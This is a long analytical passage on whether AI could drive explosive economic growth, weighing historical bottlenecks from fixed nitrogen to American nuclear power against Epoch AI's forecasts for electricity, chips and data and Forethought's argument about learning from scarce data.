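A government can't wait for researchers to agree on how likely explosive growth is before deciding whether to prepare for it. Suppose preparing costs $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage if explosive growth arrived. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of explosive growth is above 5% (10 ÷ 200). Clancy's estimate of 10 to 20% and Besiroglu's 65% are both above that threshold, so both could support preparing despite their disagreement. If preparing cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and only Besiroglu's estimate would justify it.

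Kaplow applies similar reasoning to rules about future conduct, such as licences for nuclear power plants. The regulator compares the harm that a ban would prevent with the benefits that it would sacrifice. The standard of proof depends on how bad it would be to wrongly allow the activity relative to wrongly banning it. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a lower standard, because multiplying both the harm and the benefits by ten leaves the threshold unchanged.

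The burden of proof for the same forecast can therefore fall on opposite sides, depending on the decision. Suppose a government wants to borrow heavily because it expects explosive growth to repay the debt. If it would gain $50 billion by being right and lose $450 billion by being wrong, it should borrow only if the chance of explosive growth is at least 90%. A 65% chance would be far too low for this plan, but more than enough to justify spending $10 billion on preparations.

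Forecasters should leave this adjustment to whoever makes the decision. If they raise a 3% estimate to 10% because a takeoff would be dangerous, and the government then applies its 5% threshold, the danger counts twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold. The government would pay for preparations that cost more than they are worth under the original 3% estimate.

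## Historical bottlenecks that gave way and ones that held

People who disagree about whether AI will find a substitute for a scarce metal can look at how earlier shortages ended. For each case, they can ask who saw the obstacle coming, how much high prices and hard work helped, how long it lasted, and what limited output afterwards. Scarce nitrogen fertiliser, hand spinning and slow vaccine development all gave way, while factory layouts, drug research and the cost of American nuclear power slowed progress for decades.

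### Fixed nitrogen

In his *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), the chemist William Crookes warned that the world was heading for a wheat famine. According to a review of his book, *The Wheat Problem*, he reasoned that the number of people who ate wheat had risen from about 370 million in 1870 to more than 500 million, but that the supply of suitable land could not grow much further. If the number kept rising by about 1.2% a year, there would be almost 50% more wheat eaters by 1931, when Crookes expected a serious shortage.

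Crookes wanted chemists to fix nitrogen, or turn the nitrogen in air into compounds that plants can use. Farmers relied on manure and on nitrate from Chilean mines, which Crookes expected to run out. Trials suggested that enough nitrogen could raise wheat yields from the world average of 12.7 bushels an acre to 30. If demand grew 1.2% a year, that increase would meet it for about 70 years.

Chemists delivered the remedy fairly quickly. Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in 1909, and Carl Bosch's team at the German company BASF opened a factory in 1913, 15 years after the speech. The team tested thousands of possible catalysts to speed up the reaction and designed reactors that could withstand hot, high-pressure hydrogen. During the First World War, Britain's navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it also needed to make explosives. The German government then paid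 for a much larger plant, which BASF built in about a year.

New farmland did more than synthetic fertiliser to prevent the famine predicted for 1931. Farmers in countries such as Canada and Australia ploughed up so much land that by 1931 the world had a glut of wheat, although American yields per acre had barely changed. According to The Spectator, Crookes had considered whether these farmers could grow enough extra wheat and had decided they couldn't. He was right about synthetic nitrogen, which became far more important after 1945. The next limit was the wheat itself, because traditional varieties grew too tall and fell over when farmers gave them a lot of nitrogen, until breeders introduced shorter ones.

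### Cotton spinning

Economic Historian's *A Myth of Machines* retells the traditional story, in which John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 sped up weaving so much that each weaver needed yarn from five to eight spinners. Inventors then solved the shortage with new spinning machines. The historian Styles dates James Hargreaves's spinning jenny to 1764–6, Richard Arkwright's water frame to 1769 and Samuel Crompton's mule to 1779.

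The figure of five to eight spinners comes from William Radcliffe, who wrote in 1828, long after the event. Few cotton weavers in Lancashire used the flying shuttle before Hargreaves built the jenny, and it saved little work on the narrow cloth most of them made. But people had noticed that spinning was slow. Lewis Paul patented a spinning machine in 1738, and in 1761 a London society offered a prize for one that could spin six threads at once.

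A much more local shortage probably prompted the jenny. Raw cotton prices in Amsterdam doubled during the 1740s, and Lancashire's pay rates for spinning rose by as much as half in the century before 1770. Firms that made checks and stripes could use less cotton and more linen, which was cheaper, but makers of "Blackburn greys", a cloth for printing, could not, because the pattern looked speckled unless half the yarn was cotton. Woollen manufacturers were also competing for spinners nearby. From about 1750, employers made the weavers of Blackburn greys find their own spinners. Hargreaves was probably one of these weavers, and his first jenny let one person, even a child, work eight spindles.

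An easy substitute can therefore weaken the incentive to invent. Linen solved the problem for some manufacturers, so the incentive to invent a machine was strongest where linen was unsuitable.

The jenny also failed in places that lacked suitable cotton. It worked well only with long, carefully prepared fibres, while many French spinners used short fibres from the eastern Mediterranean. The French town of Noyon received 40 jennies in the 1780s but was using only six by 1789.

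Weaving then became the slow step. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813. Twenty years later it had about 100,000. The mills also needed far more raw cotton, and American planters relieved that bottleneck by expanding slavery, a terrible harm that productivity figures don't measure.

### Covid-19 vaccines

American regulators authorised two COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, although early that year there was good evidence that testing would take years. A vaccine typically takes about ten years to develop, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines* by CoVPN, an American trial network. The previous record was four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *What the world learned from the speedy development of the covid vaccine*.

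Much of the usual delay is waiting. The research charity Wellcome's *How have Covid-19 vaccines been made quickly and safely?* lists waits for volunteers to catch the disease, for agencies to check results, and for decisions about whether to continue. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a government audit of the American vaccine programme, and McKinsey's *Fast-forward*, by the consulting firm, describe how companies and regulators shortened them:

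| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the first human doses | 30 days | Less than a week |
| Review between medium-sized and large trials, at one company | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| Order of the trials | Mostly one after another | Large trials began before the first small ones had finished |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After the trials | During the trials |

Developers overlapped steps and skipped few, though CoVPN says they skipped none. All six companies in the American programme tested their vaccines on a small group of people before starting large trials. But at least half began human trials before finishing some of the animal studies, relying partly on results from similar vaccines. One company decided that it didn't need new toxicology studies because more than ten had already been done. Another skipped the search for the smallest effective dose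 and accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

The American government had committed about $13 billion to Covid-19 vaccines by the end of 2020, and in some cases it took on the risk of manufacturing vaccines that might fail. Trial volunteers also caught the virus quickly because of the pandemic, which sped up the trials in a way that money could not have. But volunteers still received their two doses three or four weeks apart, and companies then monitored them for about two months. This waiting took up roughly a quarter of the year, and shortening it would have meant accepting weaker evidence.

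Manufacturing became the next limit. The programme aimed to produce 300 million doses, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. A later GAO audit describes difficulties giving people their first vaccinations. McKinsey expects companies and regulators will probably not repeat the most urgent measures outside a crisis, so this bottleneck may have given way only temporarily.

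### Factory electrification

American factories could buy electricity from power stations starting in the early 1880s, but the large productivity gains didn't come until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper that compared electric power with computers.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a blog post about David's work, explains that owners gained almost nothing from just replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts to support, factories could be lighter and have a single storey, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them.

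Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and about half of it some twenty years later. Owners had little reason to scrap a steam-powered building that still worked, and few architects or managers knew how to design a better one. David found that the spread of motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. In the Depression that followed, many factories stood idle because they had too few customers.

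A list of the obstacles to electric power written in 1882 would probably have included the cost of generators and cables. Factory layout would have been easy to miss, and it had no market price to show how much it mattered. Sceptics can fairly cite this case when they allow for obstacles that nobody has named. The gains did eventually come, though, so the case is evidence for a long delay.

### Drug development

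The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending has halved about every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. That is a hundredfold decline over 60 years, the same figure the drug-industry analyst Scannell gives in an essay for the OECD. The pattern is called "Eroom's law", after Moore's law for computer chips, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Many research tools improved about as fast as chips during the same period, and DNA sequencing improved even faster.

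Scannell and three co-authors proposed several explanations in 2012 for the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency. A reader's summary of their paper, *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), lists three: new drugs have to improve on all the old ones, regulators have become stricter, and researchers now screen compounds against a single molecular target even when they don't fully understand the disease.

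Scannell has since concentrated on how well laboratory tests predict what a drug will do in patients. National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* calls this perhaps the main bottleneck. Suppose that one compound in 10,000 would make a good drug, and that a laboratory test always spots it but also wrongly picks 1% of the others. Companies would have to run about 101 human trials for each success. Testing a hundred times as many compounds would find a hundred times as many drugs, but each would still take about 101 trials. A better test that wrongly picked only 0.1% would reduce this to about 11 trials per success.

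Cheap screening did little to lower the cost of developing a new drug, because screening wasn't the expensive part. High prices didn't solve the problem either. A successful drug can earn billions of dollars a year, so companies spent more on research, but for decades they got fewer new drugs per dollar.

The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, and research efficiency has since partly recovered. Possible reasons include using human genetics to choose targets, running trials on smaller groups of patients, and abandoning weak candidates sooner. The first and third help companies pick better candidates, which fits Scannell's diagnosis. Part of the recovery may instead reflect a shift towards rare diseases and cancers, for which regulators often accept smaller trials.

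### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s, American officials expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had about 100. Construction times rose from around five years to more than ten, costs rose several times over, and utilities cancelled many of their orders. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate.

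Critics had warned about accidents and waste since the early days of nuclear power, and safety rules became much stricter, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973, interest rates rose, and American utilities kept building different designs. Economists still disagree about how much each contributed.

France got a very different result with the same physics. Its state-owned utility connected more than 50 reactors, built to a few standard designs, between 1977 and 1993. French costs rose too, but nuclear power soon supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. The obstacles in the United States were therefore mostly legal, financial and organisational, yet they have lasted half a century.

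The difficulty of building nuclear reactors did little to limit the American economy, because coal and gas plants supplied the missing electricity. In the terms of growth diagnostics, reactors had a low shadow price, meaning that more of them would have added little to output. That shadow price leaves out the harm from coal and gas pollution, which utilities mostly did not have to pay for.

### The 1942 dispute over war production

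After entering the Second World War, the United States set enormous production targets, and each military service added to them separately. The War Production Board, which ran the industrial effort, appointed a Planning Committee to anticipate problems. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* described the committee's chairman, the economist Robert Nathan, as an "all-out expansionist". His colleague Simon Kuznets had helped develop national accounts, which estimate a country's total output.

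*Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (Civilian Production Administration, 1946) shows that by March 1942, the goals for munitions and construction had reached about $62 billion for that year and $110 billion for 1943. The committee expected national income to be at most $110 billion in 1942 and about $125 billion in 1943, so the 1943 goal would have taken almost 90% of that year's expected income. War spending, including soldiers' pay, was $2.5 billion a month and would have had to reach about $10 billion a month by December. The committee judged that $40 billion of munitions and construction was feasible in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943.

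Kuznets checked this conclusion against supplies of raw materials, factories and workers. In October, the estimate for 1943 was $75 billion and the goal was $97 billion, which implied a cut of 23%. Separate figures showed shortages of 26% for copper and 14% for aluminium. The estimates were rough, but they all suggested that the goal was too high.

General Brehon Somervell, the head of army supply, called the data unreliable and the economists ignorant of production. He advised that the report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men", according to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute. Somervell reasonably argued that ambitious goals can inspire greater effort, but the committee worried that impossible goals would also leave factories with unbalanced stocks of parts and use up steel on new plants that opened too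 late to help.

The War Production Board sided with the economists on 13 October. It told the military chiefs that the programme could not be achieved, and asked which deliveries they could postpone until 1944 with the least harm. The Hoover Institution's review credits the economists with delaying the invasion of Europe, although the Allies had decided in July to invade North Africa first. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) claims only that the dispute led to a key decision about how large those forces would be.

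The results for 1943 show how good the forecasts were:

| | Goal | Forecast by the committee or its advisers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions and war construction | $97 billion | $75 billion | Just under $60 billion, without construction |
| Military aircraft | 125,000 | At most 112,000 | About 86,000 |
| Merchant ships, in tons of carrying capacity | 10 million | 15 million or more | About 19 million |

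The first result, from *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), can't prove that $97 billion was impossible, because the government had scaled back the programme. But even the supposed pessimists overestimated the number of aircraft, partly because factories switched to heavier bombers. They underestimated ships, which had first claim on a lot of steel. The total was more predictable than its parts because a determined government could usually rescue one programme by taking materials from another.

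Kuznets and Nathan compared the whole plan with the whole economy, using a single unit, and then checked the answer by other methods, so they did not have to predict every shortage or decide which side had the burden of proof. Nathan also distinguished between what was feasible immediately, what was feasible with an all-out effort, and what was feasible under ideal conditions, so a critic could see which assumption to dispute. By November they had turned to the next constraint, a shortage of about 4 million workers.

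The war also shows how far urgency can speed up an economy. Munitions production grew from almost nothing, but *Industrial Mobilization* reports that total output grew by 52% between 1939 and 1944, or just under 9% a year. That is very fast for a rich country, but it is less than a third of the rate for explosive growth, and the economy began with many unemployed workers. Most of the increase in munitions came from moving people and materials out of other work. A rapid rise in one kind of output, such as computing, is therefore weak evidence that the whole economy could grow as fast.

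### What separated the bottlenecks that gave way

| Case | How long the obstacle lasted | Reward for solving it | One buyer with an urgent need | Time to test one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning | About 28 years from Paul's patent to the jenny | High for some types of cloth | No | Minutes |
| Fixed nitrogen | 15 years from the warning to the first factory | High | Only after 1914 | Hours or days for a catalyst |
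| Covid-19 vaccines | Less than a year | High, with government contracts | Yes | Months |
| Factory electrification | About 40 years | Low while the old building still worked | No | Years |
| Drug development | About 60 years of decline | Very high | No | Often a decade |
| American nuclear power | About 50 years so far | Low while coal and gas were cheap | No | 5 to 15 years |

High prices helped in Lancashire, but drug research shows that they are not enough. They encourage people to look for a solution without making it easier to find. An urgent buyer seems to help more once a solution is in sight, as with the wartime ammonia plant and the vaccines. Governments have wanted a cure for Alzheimer's disease for decades, but their funding hasn't produced one.

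Whether an obstacle is physical or legal matters less than one might expect. A legal obstacle can disappear faster than a physical one, but whether it does depends on who would gain and who would object. In 2020, regulators cut a 30-day step to a week because almost everyone wanted a vaccine. American nuclear rules proved much harder to change, since many people wanted the rules and cheap alternatives to nuclear power existed.

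The last column separates the two groups best. Hargreaves could see immediately whether a jenny made usable thread, and Bosch's team could try thousands of catalysts in a few years. A factory owner had to put up a building to learn whether a new layout worked, and a drug company may wait ten years to learn that it chose the wrong molecule. This suggests asking how long each attempt to solve a proposed bottleneck takes and how many attempts can run in parallel. But six cases are too few to establish the pattern, especially when their outcomes are already known.

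### Famous false alarms and forgotten failures

Historians and journalists enjoy retelling failed predictions of disaster. The Spectator was already doing this in 1898, when it compared Crookes's speech with the "great world coal-famine" that the economist William Stanley Jevons had supposedly predicted in 1865. Jevons had actually given a more careful warning, mainly about Britain, that rising coal costs would end its industrial lead.

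Technologies that never arrived attract less attention. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers worked on nuclear-powered aircraft, and airlines ordered supersonic jets, expecting most long flights to use them. Few people now cite these as examples of bottlenecks that held, because there was no later success to look back from.

Selective memory can distort the record badly. Suppose 100 serious obstacles arise and half of them give way. If people remember 80% of the ones that gave way but only 20% of the ones that held, they will remember 40 successes and 10 failures, so bottlenecks will seem to give way 80% of the time instead of 50%. Sceptics also have favourite examples, such as the 40-year delay in electrification, which is among the most famous in economics.

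A fairer sample would start from a list written before the outcome was known, and would follow every entry. Kuznets made such a list in a report of March 1942, where he predicted shortages of machine tools, workers and materials including rubber, aluminium, copper and steel. American factories made almost no synthetic rubber in 1941 but more than 700,000 tons in 1944, and by then new smelters had turned the aluminium shortage into a surplus. Copper stayed scarce throughout the war, so engineers used substitutes. The atomic bomb project, for example, borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for its electromagnets.

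Among these materials, a shortage was likely to ease within about two years if the government could build more factories to relieve it. But the list covered only materials, machine tools and workers, and the buyer was a government at war, so the list is weak evidence about bottlenecks such as slow experiments or unpopular laws. It also included enough real shortages to make the original plan impossible.

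### Whether AI could remove its own bottlenecks

Optimists have a good reason to distrust all of these comparisons. A spinning jenny could not design a power loom, and an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. AI might help remove its own bottlenecks by searching for catalysts, planning factory layouts and writing applications to regulators. If so, future delays would be shorter than the historical ones suggest.

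Some earlier technologies helped relieve their own bottlenecks. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design better chips. Neither technology made the whole economy grow explosively. Optimists can reply that each helped with only a few kinds of work, which is what Besiroglu says about earlier machines in general.

How much AI would have helped in past cases depends on what caused the delay. Bosch's search for a catalyst took years of skilled work, so AI might have shortened it a lot. Electrification was slow partly because few people knew how to lay out an electric factory. AI could have given every owner an expert adviser, but owners would still have had to decide whether to abandon buildings that worked.

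With Covid vaccines, there was much less design work to speed up. Moderna and its government partners settled on the design of their vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Regulators authorised it about eleven months later. Designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time, unless the resulting vaccine had also needed less testing.

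Drug development is the hardest case for optimists to explain away. For decades, drugs became more expensive to develop even as sequencing, screening and computing, which all make research faster, became enormously cheaper. The optimists' best reply is that these tools sped up the wrong steps, whereas AI could improve the choice of which molecules to test in people. But AI would probably need more data on how drugs affect patients to learn to make that choice, and much of that data comes from the slow trials it is supposed to make less necessary.

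## Electricity, chips and data

Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan could compare shortages of copper, factories and workers because they measured the whole war plan in dollars. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, similarly compares four possible bottlenecks in AI training by estimating the largest training run each would allow by 2030, measured in arithmetic operations. The number of operations used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

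| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030, in operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> | 150,000 to 5 million times |

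Given all four constraints, Epoch AI expected training runs of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations to be feasible, 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. That is just enough for fourfold annual growth to continue until 2030. Electricity would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic to halve it, and longer runs to spread the work over three times as many days. The run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). American data centres might grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with other uses taking 60 GW. If one company got a third of the remaining 30 GW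 and used 80% of its share for a single run, it would have about 8 GW.

The tightest steps in chip production were making fast memory and joining it to the processors. The number of training operations that data allows rises with the square of the supply, because developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together. Twice as much text allows four times as many operations. The last constraint is time, because a model has to process its training data in batches, one after another, and adding chips can't shorten a batch below a certain minimum.

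Taking the lowest of the four limits assumes that training needs its inputs in fixed proportions, which is only partly true. Developers can use existing models to write training data for new ones, and Epoch AI estimated that relying on this would roughly double the computing needed. A data shortage would therefore increase demand for chips and electricity. Electricity was the lowest limit partly because Epoch AI cautiously assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting, even though AI companies could pay for more power stations.

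### The forecast and the record since 2024

The largest training runs in mid-2024 took about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At fourfold growth a year, the largest would have reached about 10<sup>27</sup> by late 2026. AI companies usually keep such figures secret, but Anthropic has released some. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records.

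Most Claude models were therefore less than a tenth of the size that the trend implied for the largest runs. The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov suggests in a reply to that post that Anthropic's biggest models probably had larger training runs. Epoch AI had also forecast what would be feasible, not what companies would choose to do. Kaplan's statement is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, but strong evidence that the size of a training run is a poor measure of progress.

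IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. In Kaplan's data, for example, three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A limit on operations holds back capabilities much less if developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation.

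Total computing is a better test of the forecast than the size of a single training run, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. In 2025 each of these uses took about as much power as training did, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Anthropic's small training runs therefore didn't mean that it had all the computing it wanted. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

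By that measure, the chip forecast has done well. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30 to 100% a year and each new chip to be 44% faster than one from a year earlier, so together the chips produced each year would have 1.9 to 2.9 times the computing power of the previous year's. Actual growth since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its recent findings.

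The electricity forecast may be too low. Epoch AI's first study estimated that 30 GW would be available for AI in the United States by 2030, but *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, considers more than 50 GW plausible. That figure comes mostly from trends in chip production, investment and data centres, and the researchers did not model whether utilities could supply that much. Construction has kept up so far, with the computing power of the world's largest data centre doubling every seven months since August 2024.

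Larger sites usually take longer to build, though. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates four to five years for Meta's much bigger Hyperion. As in the drug example, such a delay permanently slows growth only if companies need to learn from one site before they can plan the next.

If chip output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will rise 39-fold in four years, compared with the 256-fold rise that fourfold annual growth would require. Leading AI companies can for a while increase their computing faster than chip output grows by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so their combined use could rise at most three- to fivefold this way.

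Money could also run short. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and has reached an annual rate of about $40 billion. Three more years at that pace would take it to $2.6 trillion, roughly 2% of world output. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding across the industry can't keep growing this fast beyond about 2029 without an enormous commercial success, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers growth to 2030 feasible, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

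### Whether electricity or chips bind

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a think-tank paper from March 2025, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. This isn't apparent from the price of electricity alone. In Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a leading AI chip cost about $30,000 and needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment. A year of electricity cost about $1,300 at 8.7 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the chip lasts four years, it costs $7,500 a year, so electricity is only about 15% of the combined annual cost.

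That low share suggests that companies will pay for more power, not that they have enough. Leaving a chip idle for a year for lack of power wastes $7,500 and saves only $1,300 on electricity, so its owner would pay several times the normal electricity price to avoid the wait. The shortage is of timely connections, and the price per kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect their value.

In 2024 new American power stations typically spent five years in the queue for a grid connection, although developers could build a gas or solar plant in under two years. New transmission lines took about ten years. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said that limits on grid capacity, permits and political support were still tightening.

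CSIS's *Power Access for AI* reports that slow grid connections are leading many sites to consider running entirely on their own generators and batteries. This is good evidence that grid connections are a binding constraint. But the gas turbines needed to generate power on site are even harder to get than large transformers, and Foley's *The Great Power Up* reports that waits for those transformers have grown from months to years. Companies can also build abroad, and the Gulf states are advertising their energy and capital. As of May 2025, though, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States.

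Chips look scarce too. Nvidia, the largest seller, has reported gross margins of roughly 70 to 75% in recent years, and memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as AI companies bought more. High margins are ambiguous evidence of scarcity, since a company with few competitors can charge a lot even when it could easily make more chips. Epoch AI provided better evidence in May 2026, when it found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

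Chip supply is responding quickly. The computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Companies are also getting more from each chip. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

One way to tell whether electricity or chips are the tighter limit is to look for idle equipment. If electricity were the tighter limit everywhere, companies would be storing chips they couldn't plug in, and would soon buy fewer. Worldwide chip sales instead kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, which weakly suggests that chips have been the tighter limit on the world's total computing, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his company was short of powered buildings, not chips. The evidence that grid connections hold back many American sites is stronger, because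 companies face long waits and spend heavily trying to avoid them.

The limits set by chips and electricity may also be almost equal, in which case adding more of only one would help little. Epoch AI's forecast that electricity will be the first limit reached by 2030 could still be right, especially since power lines take longer to build than chips.

### Data, and whether AI can learn every job

A shortage of good web text already limits how much developers gain from larger pretraining runs, but reinforcement learning has helped them work around it. They also buy data. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models that an AI can learn from. Mercor, a company that supplies such experts, was taking in about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. That is about a twentieth of what Anthropic spends on computing, which suggests that data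 limits growth less than chips do.

Those prices cover only the data that people are willing to sell, mostly in a few well-documented fields. Clancy worried about jobs that leave no record for a machine to learn from. If AI needs millions of recorded examples of each job, collecting them could take years or decades. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change society, examined and rejected this claim in September 2026.

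Forethought's argument starts with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software and so speeds up AI progress without more hardware. During this explosion, AI would invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Forethought argues that a method developed on digital tasks could also work in a factory, because learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. An AI trained to play chess is hopeless at Go, but the same learning method has produced AIs that mastered both games. Similarly, the human brain evolved for life on the savanna but can learn string theory.

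After that, collecting data would be quick. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job. Forethought expects that AI would then learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

Forethought also considers whether poor data could stop the explosion. Once AI is better than human experts, it can no longer learn by copying them. It would also know less about techniques it had just invented than about older ones that people have described on millions of web pages. Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress but argues they would slow every step by the same proportion. If two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, they might instead take six months and one and a half months, so progress would still accelerate.

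The weakest part of this argument is its reliance on a learning method that nobody has invented yet. Language models now train on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever reads or hears, and Forethought admits that it is unclear how much this ratio has improved. A reader raises a more serious problem in a comment on the article. Good researchers develop judgement about new ideas from very few examples. If AI needs the same ability to keep improving itself, the explosion can't begin until AI has the learning method that the explosion is supposed to produce. Forethought expects AI to make up for this weakness with speed, knowledge and huge numbers of copies, which is possible but untested.

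The slowdown might not be equal at every step either. If it made the first step 1.5 times as long and the second six times as long, each would take six months, and progress wouldn't accelerate at all. That could happen if AI's work gets harder to check as it becomes more advanced.

Recording many people at once could miss the most important lessons of work whose results take years to appear. Filming a thousand engineers for four months would capture about 300 years of experience, but none of them would take a bridge from the first sketch to its tenth winter. AI could study old projects instead, but only if people kept good records.

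Firms may also refuse to share their data. Forethought argues that an AI company could offer more than the data is worth to its owner, or promise to use it only for that owner. It also gives an example in which such deals fail. Three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third company could demand $4 of that because everyone would need its data. If the $9 were split equally, each company would get $3, so each would do better by being the one that refused. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is, and expects competition to overcome most refusals. Competition seems more likely to do that among sandwich makers than among hospitals, which face less of it and have stricter privacy rules.

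A lack of data therefore seems more likely to delay AI-driven growth than to cap it, but the delay could be much longer than a year. Forethought makes a good case against calculating the delay from how much data today's models need. However, its own estimate depends on an intelligence explosion, and Forethought accepts that a data shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research that would start one.

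### Sunlight and the speed of construction

AI can grow much faster than the supply of its inputs because it still uses a small share of them. The 50 GW that American AI might need by 2030 is close to 5% of the country's generating capacity. In 2024, AI chips took up only about 5% of one of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, so AI companies could outbid phone makers for the rest. A whole economy can't grow by taking resources from other users, so if its energy use rises in proportion to output, growing 30% a year requires 30% more energy each year.

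Energy use is far below its physical limit. About 100,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface, roughly 5,000 times what people use. The thousandfold rise in energy use that Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible would allow 26 years of growth at 30% a year. Supplying that much energy with 20%-efficient solar panels would require covering the entire planet, including the oceans. But the same panels on a tenth of the land would supply about 30 times today's energy use, enough for 13 years of growth at that rate, or longer if each unit of output needed less energy.

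A much nearer limit is how fast people or machines can build. The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so growing that by 30% a year would mean adding 360 GW in the first year. During the gas boom from 2000 to 2010, it added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year.

Solar panels could in principle do much better, because a panel produces as much energy in about a year as its manufacture used. If some of that energy went into making more panels, the energy supply could grow at these rates:

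| Share of energy spent on new panels | Annual growth if new panels work at once | Annual growth if they take a year to start working |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 27% |
| 100% | 172% | 76% |

Energy alone therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, although sustaining it would take more than a quarter of all energy. Real solar panels also need silicon furnaces, copper, land and installers, and they work only by day. Peak solar output in Texas grew by about 53% a year between December 2020 and September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Without more batteries, each extra panel was worth less, because the price of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93% of the price in the most expensive hour to 39% over roughly the same period.

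The same calculation for the whole economy is less encouraging. American capital is worth about two and a half to three years of output. If new output needed capital in the same proportion, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by at most 8% a year, even if labour were free and unlimited and machines never wore out. Growth of 30% a year would require investing at least three-quarters of output.

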